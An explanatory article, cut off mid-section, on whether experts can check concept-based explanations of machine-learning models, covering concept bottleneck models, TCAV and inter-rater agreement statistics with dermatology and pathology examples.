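# Can human experts check whether a model's concepts are reliable explanations?

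## What is a human-readable concept, and what is there to check?

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. Its methods explain a decision through concepts, which are properties that a person can name or recognise, such as the colour of a wing in a bird photograph or a bone spur in a knee x-ray. The literature uses the word "concept" loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, quotes a definition broad enough to include colours, objects and ideas. For checking, it matters that people can recognise the property and that someone uses it to explain what a model did.

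The older way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most effect on the output. The viewer has to guess what about those pixels mattered. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured how well people guess. They trained networks on photographs with captions printed in them, and used the networks' accuracy on caption-free photographs to work out whether the picture or the caption had driven the decisions. Then they asked 50 online workers to tell from saliency maps which had mattered more. The workers were right 52% of the time, when guessing at random would give 50%. Concepts are at least easier for an expert to dispute than highlighted patches are. For example, a dermatologist can look at a lesion and disagree that it has an "atypical pigment network".

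### One lesion in a concept bottleneck model

A dermoscopic image is a magnified photograph of the skin. In these images, many brown spots show a pigment network, a grid of brown lines. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) calls the network typical if its lines vary little in colour, thickness and spacing, and atypical if they vary more. An atypical network can be a clue to melanoma, though many unusual but benign moles have one too. Dermatologists also look for streaks at the edge of the spot, dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil, which is a structureless blue patch under a whitish haze.

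A concept bottleneck model handles the image *x* in two steps (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, *Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). A network *g* turns the image into a list of concept values, *c = g(x)*. A second function *f* computes the decision from that list alone, *y = f(c)*. The list is the bottleneck because whatever reaches the decision has to pass through it.

Suppose *g* returns four values between 0 and 1 for the lesion, and *f* multiplies each by a weight and adds the products to a constant of −2.00. All the numbers are invented.

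| Concept | Value from *g* | Weight in *f* | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.9 | +3.0 | +2.70 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.2 | +2.0 | +0.40 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.1 | +2.5 | +0.25 |
| Regular dots and globules | 0.3 | −1.5 | −0.45 |

The contributions and the constant add up to 0.90. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), turns that sum, s, into a probability of 0.71, so with a cut-off at 0.5 the output is "melanoma". The explanation is the table, or just its last column. Real explanations look much the same. In a melanoma prediction from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a blue-white veil contributes +0.76, and a concept labelled "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation" contributes +5.0.

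Suppose a dermatologist examines the lesion, finds the network perfectly regular, and changes the concept's value from 0.9 to 0.1. Its contribution falls from 2.70 to 0.30, the sum to −1.50 and the probability to 0.18, so the output changes to "benign". Replacing a concept value in this way is called an intervention. Koh and colleagues simulated interventions on knee x-rays by replacing the model's concept values with radiologists' readings. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the predicted arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. They stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, and so is not evidence about what would happen if the patient's skin or knee were different.

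Training *g* requires images on which people have marked the concepts. The function *f* can learn from those human labels (an "independent" bottleneck), from the values that *g* produces ("sequential"), or together with *g* ("joint"). Joint training uses a setting that weights concept accuracy relative to accuracy on the final task. The choice of method affects whether a value keeps its stated meaning. When Koh and colleagues set the weight on concept accuracy low enough in a joint x-ray model, giving it the *true* concept values made its predictions slightly worse. The learned values no longer lined up well with their labels.

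### Looking for a concept in a finished model

Many classifiers have no concept layer, and retraining a good one just to get explanations is undesirable. An analyst can instead look for the concept inside the existing model. In the method of Kim and colleagues, the analyst collects images that show the concept, here lesions with atypical networks, and a comparison set of random images. She runs both sets through the classifier and records the activity at one internal layer, which is a long list of numbers for each image. Then she trains a simple linear classifier on these numbers to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector, *v*, is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's side.

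The next step is to ask what happens to the melanoma score *h* if the activity *a* for an image moves a tiny distance along *v*. That is a directional derivative, *S(x) = ∇h(a) · v*. If it is positive, a little more of the concept would raise the score. Testing with concept activation vectors, TCAV for short, condenses these derivatives into one number for the class:

TCAV score = (melanoma images with *S(x)* > 0) / (all melanoma images)

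If the sign is positive for 80 of 100 melanoma images, the score is 0.8. The score counts only signs, so 80 tiny positive effects give the same score as 80 large ones. It also describes melanoma images as a class, and the lesion above would supply just one of the 100 signs. Because any set of images yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

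Lucieri and colleagues applied TCAV to a skin-lesion classifier that another laboratory had trained. Atypical networks, irregular streaks and the veil pushed its predictions towards melanoma, while typical networks and regular streaks pushed them towards harmless moles, much as textbooks describe. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence when nobody knows what the classifier relies on. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, therefore trained each of their classifiers to detect one known dermoscopic concept. Their version of TCAV recovered that concept in 11 of 16 classifiers. Part of the problem was that, in two of the three architectures, only averaging and one linear layer stood between the chosen layer and the output. The derivative is then identical for every image, so all the signs agree and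 the score can only be 0 or 1.

The method also assumes that one flat boundary can separate images with the concept from images without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network can sort tigers, lions, cows and zebras perfectly and still have no flat boundary between the striped animals and the plain ones. Koh and colleagues raise a more practical problem. Even when a linear readout predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the model's activity to alter only that concept, so there is no obvious equivalent of overwriting 0.9 with 0.1.

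### Predefined and discovered concepts

Every concept in the lesion table is predefined, meaning that people chose and described it before anyone trained or explained the model. A discovered concept starts as a recurring pattern that an algorithm extracts from the model or its data. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many, are one tool for this. A person then looks at examples and tries to name the pattern. Poeta and colleagues use the example of a cluster of green birds that a network has formed without any label for green. Concept lists that a language model writes before training fall in between, since the wording comes first but an expert may not have approved it. Discovery is useful because, as Crabbé and van der Schaar note, a list drawn up in advance presupposes knowledge of what matters. For example, no dermatologist would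 list "ink from a surgeon's pen" as a diagnostic sign, but a classifier may still respond to it. The drawback is that an expert cannot look for a discovered concept in a case until someone has worked out what it is.

### Four checks on one line of an explanation

One line of the lesion's explanation reads "atypical pigment network, 0.9, contribution +2.70". For a doctor to rely on it, the network in this lesion has to be atypical (presence), and other dermatologists have to understand the phrase as she does (shared meaning). The concept should also reappear after retraining, with other data, or after a change to the photograph that should not matter (stability). The decision also has to depend on the concept in the way stated (faithfulness). An explanation is reliable if it passes all four checks.

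Presence is the natural thing for an expert to check, because it requires only the image and the claim, and checking it catches real errors. *DermoGPT* (2026), a paper on models that reason about skin images, describes a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash called a faint pigment network atypical, citing lines of varying thickness and irregular holes, and concluded that the lesion was highly suspicious for melanoma. The lesion was benign, and the misread network was a large part of the mistake. For a set of images, the corresponding measure is concept accuracy, which is how well a model's concept values match human labels.

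Those labels are useful only if experts understand them the same way, and written definitions don't guarantee that. Lucieri and colleagues call dots regular if they cluster in the centre of the lesion or on the lines of the network. *CBVLM* (2025), a method that has general vision-language models classify medical images through concepts, defines dots as regular if their size and shape are consistent. Uniform dots around a lesion's rim are therefore irregular by the first definition but regular by the second. Long labels are also hard to apply when an image matches only part of the description. A dermatologist who sees the "dark brown to black blotches" of the +5.0 concept but also symmetric borders has no obvious answer to give. Testing whether experts share an understanding of a label requires several of them to judge the same images separately, and a measure of agreement that allows for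 chance.

An expert needs someone else's help to check stability. She can say whether brightening or rotating a photograph *should* make a difference, and she can judge whether the concepts from two runs look the same, but producing the second run requires access to the model and often to the training data. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, compares vectors learned for the same 32 concepts in the same scene classifier from two different image collections. The vectors separated images with the concept from images without it quite well in both collections, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. An expert could therefore find the concept present, as predicted, in both collections, while an analyst measuring the classifier's sensitivity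 to it would be using two nearly unrelated directions.

Someone who only looks at cases cannot check faithfulness. The pigment network may be atypical, and every dermatologist may agree that it is, but the decision may still rest on something else in the picture. Testing faithfulness requires changing something and watching the output, or computing derivatives inside the model. A concept bottleneck model makes part of this easy. Overwriting the concept's value of 0.9 with 0.1 lowered the probability from 0.71 to 0.18, so the decision does depend on that value. This doesn't show that the value depends on the pigment network and nothing else. The value can also carry information about the diagnosis that isn't part of its stated meaning, which is known as leakage.

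### Repeatable, or worthy of reliance

In everyday use, a reliable explanation is one that people can safely rely on, and the four checks are meant to establish that. Measurement theory uses the word more narrowly. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) defines test–retest reliability as the extent to which measurements taken at different times stay the same, provided that the thing measured has not changed. Validity concerns whether the instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) makes the same distinction for trained models, between measuring a well-defined quantity and merely producing repeatable outputs. Human labels also need to be tested for both reliability and validity. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), one practitioner remarks that a coder's understanding of a category changes during coding, so the same expert may apply "atypical"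 differently on Monday and Friday.

Repeatability limits validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the rule from psychological testing that the correlation between a measure and whatever it is meant to track cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. A score with a test–retest reliability of 0.40 can therefore reach a correlation of at most about 0.63, even with a criterion measured without error. But a perfectly repeatable score can still have no correlation with what it is meant to track.

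A concept's value can be repeatable and agree with an expert's judgment while measuring something else, such as ink on the skin. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that surgical skin markings raised the melanoma scores of a certified classifier. Its specificity, the share of benign lesions that it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. Suppose that doctors had drawn such marks around the more worrying lesions in the training set, and that the value labeled "atypical pigment network" had come to follow the ink. The model would give the same marked photograph 0.9 every time, and so would a model retrained on the same images. If the marked lesion also happened to have an atypical network, a dermatologist would confirm the label. To discover that the value followed the ink, she would need to see the model's values for lesions with ink and no atypical network, or someone would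 have to remove the ink from the photograph and run the model again.

Rahman and colleagues also tested real melanoma classifiers, comparing two ways of working out which concepts they use. One statistically fits a classifier's scores to concept values on real photographs. The other uses a generator to turn a concept up or down in synthetic photographs. The fit was more stable. Its concept rankings correlated at 0.98 between classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, compared with 0.88 for the generator. For regression structures, which are whitish, scar-like areas within a lesion, the fit gave a negative weight in all six classifiers trained on the main dataset, but turning the concept up in synthetic images raised the melanoma score in all six. The generator's edits also altered other concepts, so its result may be unreliable too, and the opposite signs remain unexplained.

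## How is agreement between experts measured?

After several experts separately judge the same images for a concept, a researcher summarizes their agreement with a statistic. Several such statistics exist, and for the same set of answers, one can be below 0.3 and another above 0.9. A claim that "the experts agreed well" therefore means little unless the reader knows which statistic the researcher used.

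### Two experts and a yes-or-no concept

Percent agreement is the share of images on which two experts give the same answer. Suppose two dermatologists judge 100 lesions for an atypical pigment network, with these invented results:

| | Second expert: present | Second expert: absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First expert: present | 2 | 4 |
| First expert: absent | 4 | 90 |

The two experts agree on 92 of the 100 images, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each answered "absent" 94 times, and two people who gave that answer as often without looking at the lesions would also agree on most of the images.

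Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each expert kept her own rate of "present" answers but assigned them to images at random. Each expert said "present" for 6% of images, so p_e = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less.

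Now suppose that the concept is common. Both experts say "present" for 46 images and "absent" for another 46. As before, each expert says "present" for 4 images where the other says "absent". Agreement is again 92%, but each expert now uses each answer half the time, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is therefore 0.84, almost three times its value in the first case.

The low kappa in the first case reflects real disagreement about the concept. At least one expert said "present" for ten lesions, and they agreed on only two of those. When the first dermatologist reports an atypical network, the second confirms it one time in three. The experts have shown that they agree on what a lesion without the concept looks like, but very little about the concept itself. Many researchers still regard kappa's sensitivity to rare findings as a defect, because the same two experts would get a lower value if their patients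 were healthier.

### What would an expert do if she were guessing?

Two popular alternatives to kappa keep its formula but replace p_e. Byrt and colleagues introduced one of them, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), in 1993. "Bias" here means that one expert says "present" more often than the other. For a yes-or-no question, PABAK sets chance agreement at 0.5 regardless of the answers. The formula then reduces to 2p_o − 1, which is percent agreement on a different scale and equals 0.84 for both of the cases above.

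Kilem Gwet's AC1, published in 2008, assumes that experts know the answer for most images and guess at random on the rest. It estimates the share of guesses from the answers. Random guesses would split about evenly between "present" and "absent", so if nearly all the answers are "absent", few of them can be guesses. With π as the average rate of "present", the estimated share of guesses is 4π(1 − π), which equals 1 when the two answers are equally frequent, since all of them could then be guesses. Half of the guesses would match by chance, so p_e = 2π(1 − π). In the first case π is 0.06, p_e is 0.113, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

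For the same 100 pairs of answers, chance agreement is 0.89 under kappa, 0.50 under PABAK and 0.11 under AC1, which gives coefficients of 0.29, 0.84 and 0.91. The chance rates are assumed rather than observed, and each depends on what an expert is supposed to do when she can't tell. Under kappa, she guesses at her usual rate. Under PABAK, she tosses a coin on every image, and under AC1 she does so only on the hard images, of which there are few. A dermatologist who is unsure and knows that atypical networks are rare will probably write "absent", which is closer to kappa's assumption than to a coin toss. But no one assumption is right in general, and the safest thing a study can do is print the two-by-two table.

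The choice of agreement statistic can change the impression a study gives. In *MATCH*, Raimondi, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that attaches topic labels to scientific articles. They work for the publisher MDPI and asked 22 of its employees, all with doctorates, to judge whether the labels were relevant. Two people judged each article independently, and they agreed on 76% of the 1,979 labels that received two verdicts. Because the answer was so often "relevant", the paper reports PABAK (0.52) and AC1 (0.66) but not kappa. Its figures imply that experts called about 82% of labels relevant. Two people guessing at that rate would agree about 70% of the time, which puts kappa at roughly 0.2. In mathematics, the pair agreed on only 55% of labels. AC1 was still 0.22, but kappa calculated the same way would be around zero.

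### More experts, graded answers and gaps

Different agreement coefficients suit different kinds of data. Concept studies often have more than two experts, ask for a grade from 1 to 5, or have missing answers because an expert skipped an image.

| Measure | Raters | Kind of answer | Missing answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | Two, or the average over all pairs | Labels | Uses the pairs that exist |
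| Cohen's kappa | Two | Labels; a weighted version takes ordered grades | Drops the image |
| Fleiss' kappa | Usually three or more | Labels | Needs equally many answers per image |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Labels, ordered grades or measurements | Keeps any image with two answers |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numerical ratings | Standard formulas need a full table |
| Kendall's tau | Two | Rankings or ordered grades | Drops the item |
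| Kendall's W | Usually three or more | Rankings | Needs full rankings |

Fleiss' kappa (1971) extends kappa to a panel. For each image, the analyst takes every pair of raters and calculates the share that agree. If four of five experts say "present", six of the ten pairs agree, so the image scores 0.6. The average over images is p_o. To get chance agreement, the analyst squares each answer's share of all ratings and adds the squares. The rest of the formula is the same. The raters can be different people for each image, as long as the number of raters stays the same. Fleiss' kappa treats all mismatches alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 5.

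Krippendorff's alpha, from the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, works with disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same image. D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings, whichever images they belong to. If ratings of the same image are on average no more alike than any two ratings, D_o equals D_e and alpha is 0. For the first table above, alpha is 0.29, almost the same as kappa.

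To compute alpha, the analyst chooses a distance function, which sets how much any two ratings disagree. For labels, the distance is 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they don't. For measurements, it is usually the squared difference, and for ordered grades it usually depends on how many ratings lie between the two. The choice can change alpha a great deal, so a published alpha is hard to interpret without its distance function. Suppose two experts grade the irregularity of four pigment networks, and give 1 and 2 to the first, 2 and 2 to the second, 4 and 5 to the third, and 5 and 4 to the fourth. If the grades are treated as labels, the experts agree on only one image, and alpha is 0.09. If they are treated as numbers, the experts never differ by more than one point, while the images range over the whole scale, and alpha is 0.84.

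The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical ratings. It divides the variation in the ratings into a part due to real differences between images, a part due to some experts being stricter than others, and a remainder. In the version called ICC(2,1), the coefficient is the images' share of the total:

ICC(2,1) = σ²_images / (σ²_images + σ²_experts + σ²_remainder)

ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average over k experts, and its formula divides the last two terms by k. A single-expert value of 0.30 becomes 0.68 for the average of five. ICC(2,k) is the relevant measure if a model learns from a panel's average grade, but the lower ICC(2,1) is relevant if one doctor will read the explanation alone.

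*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) found this gap with lay raters. In the study, 167 people rated explanations of the form "the prediction would have changed if these features had been different", with about 24 sets of ratings for each explanation. Agreement between individuals was low, and the reliability of the averages was higher but still modest. The study also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, which a reader might mistake for Krippendorff's alpha. Cronbach's alpha measures whether one person's answers to several questions move together, so here it shows that someone who found an explanation plausible also tended to find it satisfying and sufficiently detailed. It can be this high even if people disagree completely with each other.

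### Rankings

Sometimes experts find it easier to say which of two lesions has the more irregular network than to grade either one. Kendall's tau compares two such rankings. The analyst goes through all pairs of items, counts those that both experts put in the same order (C) and those that they put in opposite orders (D), and computes

τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs)

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. If one expert ranks four lesions A, B, C, D and the other ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

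Ties complicate rank correlation, especially when the rankings come from ratings on a five-point scale. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, a company preprint, compared automatic scores for emotional-support conversations with the supporters' own ratings, which bunched near the top of the scale. A shortcut formula for Spearman's rank correlation, which is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks, gave 0.40, while Kendall's tau with a correction for ties gave 0.15. The two measures are on different scales, but the drop is much larger than that difference would produce, since a Spearman value of 0.40 would correspond to a tau of about 0.27 on well-behaved data without ties.

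Kendall's W covers a whole panel. If *m* experts each rank *n* items, the analyst adds up the ranks that each item received. When the experts agree, some items collect very low totals and others very high ones, and when they don't, all the totals come out similar. With S as the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Kendall's W runs from 0 to 1, but random rankings by m experts give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.2 for five experts and 0.11 for nine. Converting W to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of experts, which is (mW − 1) / (m − 1), makes panels of different sizes easier to compare.

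### Where the thresholds come from

The most popular scale for interpreting kappa comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), by the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They needed consistent words for discussing an example in which neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis. They said the divisions were arbitrary, and they did not consider the consequences of a wrong diagnosis when setting them.

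Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. He advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. These figures come from a policy that he and his colleagues adopted for a 1969 study of violence on television. He also advised researchers to choose a threshold based on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. This is good advice, but people follow it much less often than they cite the numbers.

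Both scales are conventions, and they conflict. Landis and Koch call a kappa of 0.65 "substantial". For yes-or-no labels, alpha is nearly the same quantity as kappa, but Krippendorff considers an alpha of 0.65 too low for even a tentative conclusion. Researchers also apply Landis and Koch's terms to PABAK and AC1, so the experts' agreement in the rare-concept example is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by the other two.

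Small samples make these labels even less reliable. If the second dermatologist in that example changed her answer on one lesion and agreed with her colleague that the network is atypical, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42, and agreement would move from "fair" to "moderate". The standard large-sample formula gives the original kappa a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.65. When a concept is rare, even a hundred images are a small sample, because only a handful of them carry information about the disputed answer.

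### Within one point of each other

When people rate explanations as a whole, agreement coefficients are often close to zero. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. It introduces the Manifestation Unit Protocol, a format for storing what is known about each component of a neural network so that a language model can answer questions such as "Which dimensions relate to smiling?" Nine evaluators, from beginners to experts, gave 315 ratings of the language model's answers about a network that generates faces. They scored seven qualities on a five-point scale, including correctness, usefulness and whether the explanation reflects the model's behaviour.

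Average alpha was 0.021 and Fleiss' kappa was −0.022. The ICC was 0.066 for a single evaluator and only 0.377 for the average of all nine. Yet 78.4% of paired ratings were within one point of each other. Results for a second network, an image classifier, were nearly the same, with an alpha of −0.009 and 75.9% of paired ratings within one point.

Chouman and colleagues conclude that the evaluators agreed in practice but differed in calibration. They say the experts were stricter than the beginners but ranked the explanations in the same order, and that coefficients such as alpha penalise the difference in strictness. Such a difference can lower alpha even when the rankings are identical. If one rater gives three explanations 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, alpha (with squared differences) is only 0.55.

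The published numbers don't fit that explanation. For the face network, beginners' ratings averaged 4.17, intermediates' 4.11 and experts' 3.76. If the groups were equally large, those gaps would contribute a variance of about 0.03. The variance of all the ratings must have been around 1, judging from their average and how tightly they bunched. Removing the differences in strictness between groups would therefore barely change the ICC. Individuals may have differed more than the group averages did, but even if strictness accounted for half of all the variation, removing it would only raise the ICC from 0.066 to 0.13.

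A simpler explanation for the 78% is that most of the ratings were 4s and 5s. The kappa and the exact agreement of 32.1% together imply that randomly paired ratings would have matched exactly about 34% of the time. In a hypothetical distribution with that rate of chance matches and the right average, 4.01, 34% of the ratings are 5s, 45% are 4s, 12% are 3s, 6% are 2s and 3% are 1s. Two ratings drawn from it at random are within one point of each other 77% of the time. Other distributions with the same average would give somewhat different figures, but the alpha of 0.021 also suggests that agreement was close to chance, because it means that ratings of the same explanation disagreed about 98% as much as ratings picked from the whole pool.

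The study also cites Kendall's W as evidence that the evaluators shared an ordering. W was 0.260 for the face network, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.17, and 0.083 for the classifier. With nine evaluators, random rankings would give an average W of 0.11, so the classifier's value is below chance. W here measures agreement on the order of the seven qualities, e.g. whether coherence scored higher than usefulness, not on which explanations were better.

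These results don't prove that the raters answered at random. Alpha would be near zero even for careful raters if all the explanations were about equally good, because there would be hardly any difference for them to agree on. Rare concepts cause the same problem. A study can avoid it by including some deliberately bad explanations and checking whether the raters give them lower grades.

### Do experts agree better on rankings than on scores?

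Agreement was only slightly higher in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026). Four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated explanations of decisions made by predictive controllers, such as turning on a greenhouse's heating because a cold morning was forecast. On the greenhouse cases they had in common, alpha was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy. The paper calls 0.26 "moderate", a word that Landis and Koch reserve for values above 0.40. The low agreement on accuracy is the most worrying, since technical correctness ought to be less a matter of taste than clarity.

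Naagarajan and colleagues respond that experts can disagree about how good an explanation is and still agree about which of two is better. The experts compared the researchers' method with LIME and SHAP, two established methods that score the importance of each input. They preferred the new method in 62% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the other method and the criterion.

These percentages show that the new method was more popular, but they don't measure agreement. For example, 68% thought that it identified the root cause better than LIME did. The experts would have agreed perfectly if they all preferred the new method in the same 68% of cases and LIME in the other 32%. But the figure would also be 68% if each expert favoured the new method that often regardless of the case. Two such experts would agree in 0.68² + 0.32², or 56%, of comparisons, and kappa would be zero. Distinguishing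 between these possibilities requires knowing which method each expert chose in each case.

*A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for rankings. Five people rated several competing methods' explanations of why 30 news claims were true or false. Alpha was 0.36 for how misleading an explanation was, and between 0.10 and 0.13 for informativeness, soundness and readability. Normalising the scores, to allow for people using the scale differently, raised those three to between 0.23 and 0.30. Calibration does seem to have been part of the problem here, though alpha remained far below any usual threshold. Kendall's W for the ranking of the methods was much higher, at 0.64 to 0.79, which with five raters corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.74.

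The alphas measure agreement on scores for individual explanations, while W measures agreement on the ranking of whole methods, so a high W doesn't show that the individual scores are reliable. If the ranking used each person's average over the 30 claims, the averaging alone would have shrunk the random part of the scores by a factor of about five and a half. One method was also easy to rank. It was an older method whose explanations were disconnected sentences copied from news reports, and it came last for soundness and readability. Raters who agree on the worst method can produce a fairly high W while disagreeing about the others. Five people can therefore probably identify which method writes better explanations on average, but one person's score for a single explanation is still not very reliable.

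Whether to compare experts' scores or their rankings for a concept depends on how the answers will be used. Rankings are enough if a researcher only wants to know whether a model's values for "atypical pigment network" rise with the irregularity that experts see. But a concept bottleneck model usually learns from labels that say "typical" or "atypical", and an expert who intervenes has to enter an actual value. Two dermatologists who rank every lesion identically but draw the line between those labels in different places mean different things by "atypical". They will label borderline lesions differently, and a model trained on one's labels will look wrong to the other.

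### Agreement and error

Experts can agree on most cases and still be wrong on most of them. Suppose each of the 100 lesions in the first example has a correct answer. The experts disagreed on eight, so one of them was wrong each time, and their average error rate is at least 4%. They could also both be wrong on the other 92, which would raise the average to at least 96%.

Experts who learned from the same textbook are likely to share its mistakes and conventions. For example, the skin-lesion literature contains two conflicting definitions of regular dots. Two panels, one trained on each definition, could both reach an alpha of 0.9 and still contradict each other. A high coefficient shows that these particular raters apply the label alike. Checking whether they apply it correctly requires an outside standard, such as a biopsy, and many visual concepts have no such standard.

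Alpha is calculated from the experts' answers alone, without any information about the classifier. Even perfect agreement about the pigment network is therefore no evidence that the classifier uses it.

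## Do experts agree on concepts that were defined in advance?

Experts often already share the meanings of predefined concepts. Long before anyone built a model, people in many professions had named the important properties, written them into textbooks and trained newcomers to recognise them. Dermatologists, for example, describe lesions in a fixed set of terms for size, shape, texture and colour, and some of the terms have exact limits. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) describes a raised lesion more than 1 cm across as a plaque if it is less than 1 cm high, and as a nodule if it is 1 cm or higher. A dermatologist can check a model built on these terms without learning anything new, and she can use the same terms to ask a colleague for a second opinion. If experts can't agree on concepts like these, they are unlikely to agree on patterns that an algorithm has found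 and someone has named afterwards.

### One dermatologist and 48 terms

SkinCon is a collection of skin photographs with concept labels from this lexicon. Two dermatologists chose 48 terms, such as "plaque", "scale" and "erosion", using a standard textbook, and both approved the list before the labelling began. One dermatologist then labelled the concepts present in each of 3,230 photographs from online atlases and 656 from a second collection. The team gave no detailed definitions, because dermatologists learn the terms in training.

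Daneshjou and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. First, another dermatologist looked at 323 of the photographs with their labels shown and agreed with 1,056 of the 1,082 labels (97.6%). This is a weak test, because people tend to accept a plausible label they are shown, and the count leaves out any concepts that the first dermatologist missed.

For the second check, two dermatologists labelled 956 photographs from scratch, and their answers matched the SkinCon labels 94% of the time. This is better evidence, but the 94% is not corrected for chance, which matters because most of the 48 concepts are absent from most photographs. The 323 photographs in the first check had an average of 3.35 labels each. Suppose that the 94% counts all 48 yes-or-no answers per photograph, and that the new labellers marked about as many concepts as the original one did. A new labeller and the original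 one would then disagree on about 2.9 concepts per photograph. When one of them marked a concept, the other would mark it only about 57% of the time. Kappa over all the answers would be about 0.54, which is respectable but much less impressive than 94%.

Even when the labels are imperfect, the shared vocabulary also lets doctors question how a model weighs each feature, which they couldn't do if the features had no names. Daneshjou and colleagues took an existing classifier of malignant skin lesions and made it decide from 22 of the concepts. On the second collection, its AUC (the chance that a random malignant lesion gets a higher score than a random benign one) went from 0.595 to 0.639. Neither number is good, but using named concepts didn't make the classifier less accurate. Ulcers and visible small blood vessels push its decision towards "malignant", as a dermatologist would expect. Scars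 push it towards "benign", and a dermatologist might object that skin cancers sometimes return next to the scar from an earlier removal.

### How well do specialists agree?

Few studies measure how much experts agree on the same concepts that a model uses as its explanation. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* is one that does. Pathologists use the Gleason system to grade prostate cancer by how far the glands have lost their normal structure, and the grades in current use run from 3 to 5. The study's model, GleasonXAI, marks tissue features such as "poorly formed glands" in an image, and each feature belongs to one of the grades. For the training data, 47 pathologists marked these features on 1,015 images, with three pathologists for each image.

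Other studies report how much experts agree on findings that a model *outputs*. Szolnoky, Blilie and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Holes*, trained a model to detect cribriform growth, in which prostate cancer cells form sheets with sieve-like holes. Cribriform growth implies a Gleason grade of at least 4, so it could be used to explain another model's grade, but here it is the output. Guo, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Cross-Modal Understanding*, sorted glomeruli, the filtering units of the kidney, into five classes by type of damage. Lomans, Angerilli and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides*, used a model to find three types of tumour cell in an inherited stomach cancer. *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), a data set on how people examine pathology slides, is a useful comparison because its participants gave complete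 diagnoses.

| Study | What people judged | Role in the model | Raters and cases | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GleasonXAI | Tissue features | Concepts in the explanation | 3 per image, 1,015 images | Fleiss' kappa −0.05 to 0.86, depending on feature and group |
| Szolnoky and colleagues | Cribriform growth | Output | 9 pathologists, 88 slides | Each pathologist's average kappa with the others 0.35 to 0.62 |
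| Guo and colleagues | Class of glomerulus | Output | 3 raters, 500 image patches | Fleiss' kappa 0.76 |
| Lomans and colleagues | Type of tumour cell | Output | 5 pathologists, 19 images | Mean F1 0.42 |
| *PathoGaze1.0* | Lymph-node diagnosis | None (diagnosis only) | 10 participants, 60 slides | Mean pairwise kappa 0.56 |

The F1 score in the table is twice the number of cells that two pathologists marked as the same type, divided by the total number of marks they made. It is not corrected for chance, though two people would rarely mark the same cell by accident.

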